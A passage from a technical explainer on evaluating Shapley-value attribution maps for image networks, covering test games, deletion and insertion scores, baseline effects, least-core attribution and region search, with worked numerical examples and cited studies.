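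Agreement can't reveal bias, so finding it requires a game whose exact values are known. The 12-pixel test suggested for DeepSHAP works here too, with 12 of the 196 patches varying and the other 184 always visible. This keeps every patch at its real size, unlike merging patches into a coarse grid. Repeating the test with those 184 patches hidden covers the sparse images too. A useful measure is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the exact values. A result of 0.1 means the errors are small compared with the differences between patches.

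To test an estimator with all 196 players, one can replace the network with a formula. Let each patch add a fixed amount, and let each of several groups add a further amount when all its members are visible. A patch's Shapley value is its own amount plus an equal share of the amount for every group it belongs to. The formula should include some negative amounts, a null player and a few large groups. Kumar and colleagues' product model is a harder test, in which the score is zero unless every input is visible and all inputs get equal shares. Permutation sampling assigns the whole score to the last patch in each order, so after 100 orders at least 96 of the 196 patches still have an estimate of zero.

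To test the code that masks the image, which a formula doesn't test, one can use a hand-built network from *AttributionLab* by Zhang and colleagues. The network's logit for each colour is the number of pixels of that colour. If hidden pixels take the background colour, revealing an orange pixel always adds 1 to the "orange" logit. On the map for that logit, every orange pixel therefore has a Shapley value of 1, and every other pixel has 0.

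The last check for component maps is to compare their sum with the map computed directly. This tests the code but not the accuracy of either map.

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks as the sample grows | An estimator that doesn't enforce efficiency, with too few samples |
| The gap stays the same however large the sample | Different baselines for v(no players) and the map, or a probability mixed up with a logit |
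| The gap is zero but runs disagree | Too few orders, or players that are too small |
| Runs agree but exact values differ | Uncorrected decision trees, wrong coalition weights, or coalitions of only a few sizes |
| A cropped margin gets credit | A trained explainer's error, an equal-shares correction, or a misplaced mask |
| The same masked image gives different outputs | A network still in training mode |
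| The summed and direct maps differ | Different coalitions, wrong weights, or a nonlinear step after the components |
| Everything agrees until the baseline changes | No error: a new baseline defines a new game |

### Five scores and what they reward

Researchers usually judge how well a map explains a prediction by altering the image or by comparing the map with a human's outline of the object.

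| Score | Procedure | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove regions from the full image, highest-ranked first, and average the output; lower is better | Ranking first the regions the network can't do without |
| Insertion | Reveal regions on a blank image, highest-ranked first, and average the output; higher is better | Ranking first a small set of regions that is enough for a high output |
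| Sensitivity-n | Remove n random regions many times and correlate the fall in output with the sum of their attributions | Correct signs and relative sizes |
| Retraining after removal | Remove the top-ranked regions from all images, train a new network and measure its loss of accuracy; a larger loss is better | Finding everything that identifies the class, including duplicates |
| Overlap | Compare the brightest areas with an object's outline or bounding box | Highlighting the object |

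In the three-pixel example, the Shapley map ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3. Revealing them in that order gives logits of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the insertion score is 1. Removing them in the same order gives 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the deletion score is 0.25. No other ranking of these pixels does better on either score. But both scores depend only on the ranking, so a map with attributions ten times too large would get the same scores.

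### Removal scores and the baseline

A Shapley map summarises the network's outputs on images whose removed pixels are set to a particular baseline. A deletion test with the same baseline uses outputs from the same game. The test's baseline can decide which map scores better, as in the earlier edge detector example. The left pixel is white and the right pixel is black, so a black-baseline map ranks the left pixel first and a white-baseline map ranks the right pixel first. When the test paints removed pixels black, the outputs are 3, 0 and 0 for the first map and 3, 3 and 0 for the second. The deletion scores are 1 and 2, and lower is better, so the black-baseline map wins. When the test paints removed pixels white, the scores swap and the white-baseline map wins.

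Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked several standard attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs under 40 set-ups, which varied the network, the number of regions and what replaced the removed regions. Removing the regions with the highest attributions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing those with the lowest first produced 23. Someone promoting a new method could therefore choose a set-up in which it does well.

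Part of the problem is that the two scores leave different amounts of room for improvement. Suppose the average probability is 0.2 when regions disappear in random order. A perfect map can then lower the deletion score by at most 0.2 but raise the insertion score by up to 0.8. Insertion produces the same images as removing the lowest-ranked regions first, only in reverse order, so the two give the same score. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels the random level. With this difference, the 40 set-ups gave only seven different rankings, which disagreed only about the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

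The same research tested how much Shapley maps gain from filling masked regions the same way the test does. The map with the matching filling came first in six of eight comparisons and lost the other two by less than 0.002. In one test, which filled gaps using the surrounding pixels, the matching Shapley map scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched one 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35. Occlusion scored 0.33, and adding one region at a time to a fully masked image scored 0.25, although both used the same filling as the test. This is good evidence that averaging over many coalitions ranks regions better than only removing each from the full image or only adding each to a fully masked one, though it comes from one network and images divided into only 25 regions.

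The output can also fall because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) found that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 42% when each image was missing the one patch whose removal did the most harm. They then fine-tuned the network with one random patch missing from half of the training images. Accuracy on whole images hardly changed, but accuracy with the worst-case patch missing rose to 54%, so the unfamiliar hole had caused much of the original fall.

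Their score ranks patches by how much the logit drops when each is removed alone, then compares this ranking with the map's. Scores can be compared between networks because stretching all the logits doesn't change a ranking. In their tests, networks designed to be explainable scored better than standard ones. But the score treats occlusion as the correct answer and, as they acknowledge, ignores combinations of patches. In the three-pixel example, occlusion would score a perfect 1 and the exact Shapley values only 0.87.

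### Retraining and object outlines

Retraining the network after removing the highlighted pixels adapts it to incomplete images, but the new network may learn to use whatever is left. If a map highlights one of two similar ears, the new network can rely on the other. Accuracy then stays high even if the original network used only the highlighted ear. Each attribution method also requires its own retrained network, which makes comparisons between methods less fair.

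The new network can also exploit the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that when removed pixels took one fixed colour, the masks alone contained almost as much information about the class as the masked images did. A map that traces the object neatly can therefore score badly, because the outline of the removed area still helps the network identify the class.

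Scoring a map by its overlap with the object's outline avoids the need for altered images, but it assumes that the network relies on the object. If a classifier identifies huskies by the snow around them, a correct map highlights the snow and scores lower than one that wrongly highlights the dog. Zhang and colleagues produced a small example of this by training a network on two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so with only the edge shapes present. With only the central shapes, it did no better than guessing, so an accurate map would leave them blank even though they are the most prominent objects.

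Overlap is more informative when the researcher has established which parts the network uses. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced synthetic pictures of birds whose parts, such as a beak or a wing, can be removed one by one without leaving a grey hole. The change in the network's output shows which parts it uses.

### Tests with a hand-built network

The main test in *AttributionLab* uses the colour-counting network on which DeepSHAP gave wrong signs. Zhang and colleagues scored each method's maps with F1, which combines the share of the highlighting that is correct with the share of relevant pixels that the map highlights. A method needed an F1 of at least 0.5 to pass.

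Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the network's true background, an almost black grey. The segment-based method LIME failed with one segmentation algorithm, passed one threshold but fell below the other, 0.6, with a second algorithm, and passed both with a third. The team didn't test exact Shapley values, which would have had the right signs everywhere with the true background as the baseline, because revealing a pixel of the winning colour always raises that colour's probability and revealing a pixel of a competing colour always lowers it.

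The network can also reproduce a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels switch on for any colour outside the expected set, such as the black that a test paints over removed pixels, and disturb the count. The researchers ranked eight methods by their true accuracy and by three removal scores, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlations they report don't match their printed rankings, so the table also gives values recalculated from those rankings.

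| Correlation with true accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra channels on, reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Extra channels off, reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Extra channels on, recalculated | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Extra channels off, recalculated | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In both versions, all three scores become less reliable when unfamiliar colours disturb the network. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there were only eight methods and the two versions defined accuracy differently. Accuracy covered only pixels that count in favour when the channels were on, but all relevant pixels when they were off.

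In a simpler test on black-and-white images, where black was the correct baseline, the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00 for 11 methods. Removal scores can therefore work well when the network handles the altered images predictably. With a real photograph, it is safer to repeat the test with several baselines and distrust any ranking that changes between them.

### What does the average mean?

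Kumar and colleagues object that the average of the marginal contributions may not have a clear meaning, even though each contribution does. When patch i joins coalition S, the change in score explains why the score is v(S ∪ {i}) and not v(S). They cite research showing that people explain events by choosing one relevant contrast, and they doubt that averaging over all possible contrasts gives a sensible summary.

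One example is a beetle whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If the beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values largely match this preference, with 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. If it has only one, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, because both are necessary for this beetle. The preference for temperature then depends on knowing about other beetles, and a map of a single prediction doesn't contain that information.

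A positive attribution also doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the score, because it compares the input only with its baseline. Take a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so the input gets an attribution of 2, but any change to x from there lowers the score. Similarly, a bright patch with a large positive attribution might lower the score if it were brighter.

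These objections are reasons not to treat the average as advice or as a complete explanation, but the comparisons by Blücher and colleagues show that it can still rank regions well. With the stored outputs, one can also report individual contrasts, such as an important patch's effect when it appears first and its effect when it completes the image.

### Redundant regions and irrelevant features

Duplicates can shift credit to other parts of the image as well as split it among themselves. Suppose a score rises by 6 only when a dog's nose and at least one ear are visible. If the picture has one ear, the nose and the ear get 3 each. A second ear raises the nose's share to 4 and leaves each ear with 1. Kumar and colleagues derive this shift for a data set that contains the same feature twice, and point out that two fairness audits could reach different results for what is effectively the same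 model.

One reply is that the network's situation really has changed, because it can now do without one ear but not without the nose. Treating both ears as one player gives the ears 3 and the nose 3 again, which suits a question about the ears as a whole. A report should say which regions can substitute for each other, and calculate a group's value as a single player when the question is about the group.

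Shapley values can also conflict with a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the predicted label. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can get a value of zero.

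A pixel can have a nonzero Shapley value even if it belongs to no minimal set of pixels that guarantees the output. Let the output be 1 if pixel 1 is white or pixel 2 is black, and suppose both pixels are white. Pixel 1 guarantees the output by itself, so pixel 2 belongs to no minimal set. If hidden pixels are equally likely to be black or white, the Shapley values are 3/8 for pixel 1 and −1/8 for pixel 2. Pixel 2's value is negative because revealing it first lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. This effect on the average output is real, but it is irrelevant to what guarantees the label. When a guarantee is needed, it is better to look for a sufficient set directly. It is not known how often trained image networks produce the worst reversals.

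### Distracting context and the least core

*Seeing Through Distractions*, a paper from October 2026, is about regions that help in sparse images but hurt in the full one. It defines a contextual distractor as a region that lowers the class logit when added to the rest of the image. Suppose a cat fills two patches and a third contains a red marker.

| Visible patches | none | marker | one cat patch | one cat patch and marker | both cat patches | all three |
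|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "cat" | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 15 |

Each cat patch has a Shapley value of 7. The marker adds 3 when it appears first or second and subtracts 3 when it appears last, so its Shapley value is (3 + 3 − 3) / 3 = 1, although the full image would score higher without it.

The paper's alternative is the least core, also from game theory. It looks for attributions x(i) that add up to the total and give every coalition S at least what it earns alone:

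Σ x(i) ≥ v(S), summed over every player i in S.

That is impossible here, because the two cat patches score 18 on their own and the total is only 15. The least core lowers every requirement by the same amount ε, the smallest that works. Here ε is 3, so the cat patches must get at least 15 together and the marker at least 0. Since the total is 15, the marker gets exactly 0. In the proof for larger images, the requirement for the rest of the image likewise limits a distractor's attribution to at most its effect on the full image plus ε.

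To test this, the researchers trained networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog image and 30% of the cat images. They then selected cat images in which the marker raised the "cat" logit when little of the cat was visible and lowered the logit when much of the cat was visible. In a ResNet-50, the average attribution per marker patch was 0.22 with Shapley values and 0.04 with the least core. In a vision transformer, it was 0.42 with Shapley values and −0.22 with the least core.

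They also examined regions of ImageNet photographs that human annotators had judged not to be part of the main object. In one photograph, adding the fire to an image that showed most of a stove lowered the "stove" logit from 9.0 to 7.8. The fire still had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core value of 0.85.

| Network and regions | Shapley, mean | Least core, mean | Shapley higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
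| ResNet-50, 354 distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, 200 control regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| Vision transformer, 108 distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| Vision transformer, 200 control regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The team selected the distractors because their effect changed sign, so the results don't show how common such regions are. They also don't show that the Shapley values are wrong, since the fire does raise the score when little else is visible. The two methods differ mainly in which contexts they count. For the ResNet-50 trained with markers, an average that included each of the other patches with a probability of 0.2 gave the marker 0.46 more than the least core did, while an average with a probability of 0.8 gave it 0.15 less than the least core.

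The least core sets a requirement for every coalition, so the researchers worked with a sample of several thousand coalitions. Many maps can satisfy the requirements equally well. In the cat example, the two cat patches can get any amounts from 6 to 9 that add up to 15. For the ImageNet tests, the researchers therefore chose the map with the smallest sum of squares.

With that rule, component maps no longer add up to the logit's map. In the three-pixel example, the least-core maps of h(1) and h(2) are (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½), the same as their Shapley maps. Their weighted sum is (1, ½, −½), but the least-core map of the logit is (½, ½, 0). Anyone who wants to trace a score through its components can keep the Shapley map and check for distractors separately by removing a suspicious region from the full image. This takes one extra evaluation, and if the logit rises, the region is a distractor.

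### Searching for the best regions

A direct search may work better than any attribution map for finding a small set of regions that preserves a prediction. A greedy search reveals one region at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, from July 2026, improves on this by first searching for a good starting set. With 64 regions per image and a CLIP network, its best version raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on one set of photographs.

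The paper describes Shapley-style methods as only moderately faithful, but its main comparisons don't include one. A simple example still gives a reason to expect search to do better on insertion. Suppose the first of a dog's ears to be inserted adds 4 to a score, the second adds nothing, and the nose always adds 3. The Shapley values are 2 for each ear and 3 for the nose, so the nose is inserted first and the score rises by 3. A greedy search inserts an ear first, which raises the score by 4, then the nose, then the other ear.

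| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley: nose, ear, ear | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Greedy search: ear, nose, ear | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The search scores better on insertion because it can leave the second ear until later, but worse on deletion because removing one ear changes nothing. The paper's results show a similar trade-off. For a ResNet-101, its best version raised insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142. The search is designed to maximise the output on masked images, so a high insertion score partly reflects that design.

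Search also has practical value. The researchers applied it to two models that answer questions about images, using cases where the model had wrongly answered that an object was present. Showing the model only a small set of regions found by the search corrected 255 of 270 answers for one model and 288 of 300 for the other. A Shapley map isn't designed to find such a set, since it gives similar regions similar values even when one of them would be enough. But the search doesn't divide the score among the regions, so its results can't replace component maps or show how much each region raised or lowered a logit.
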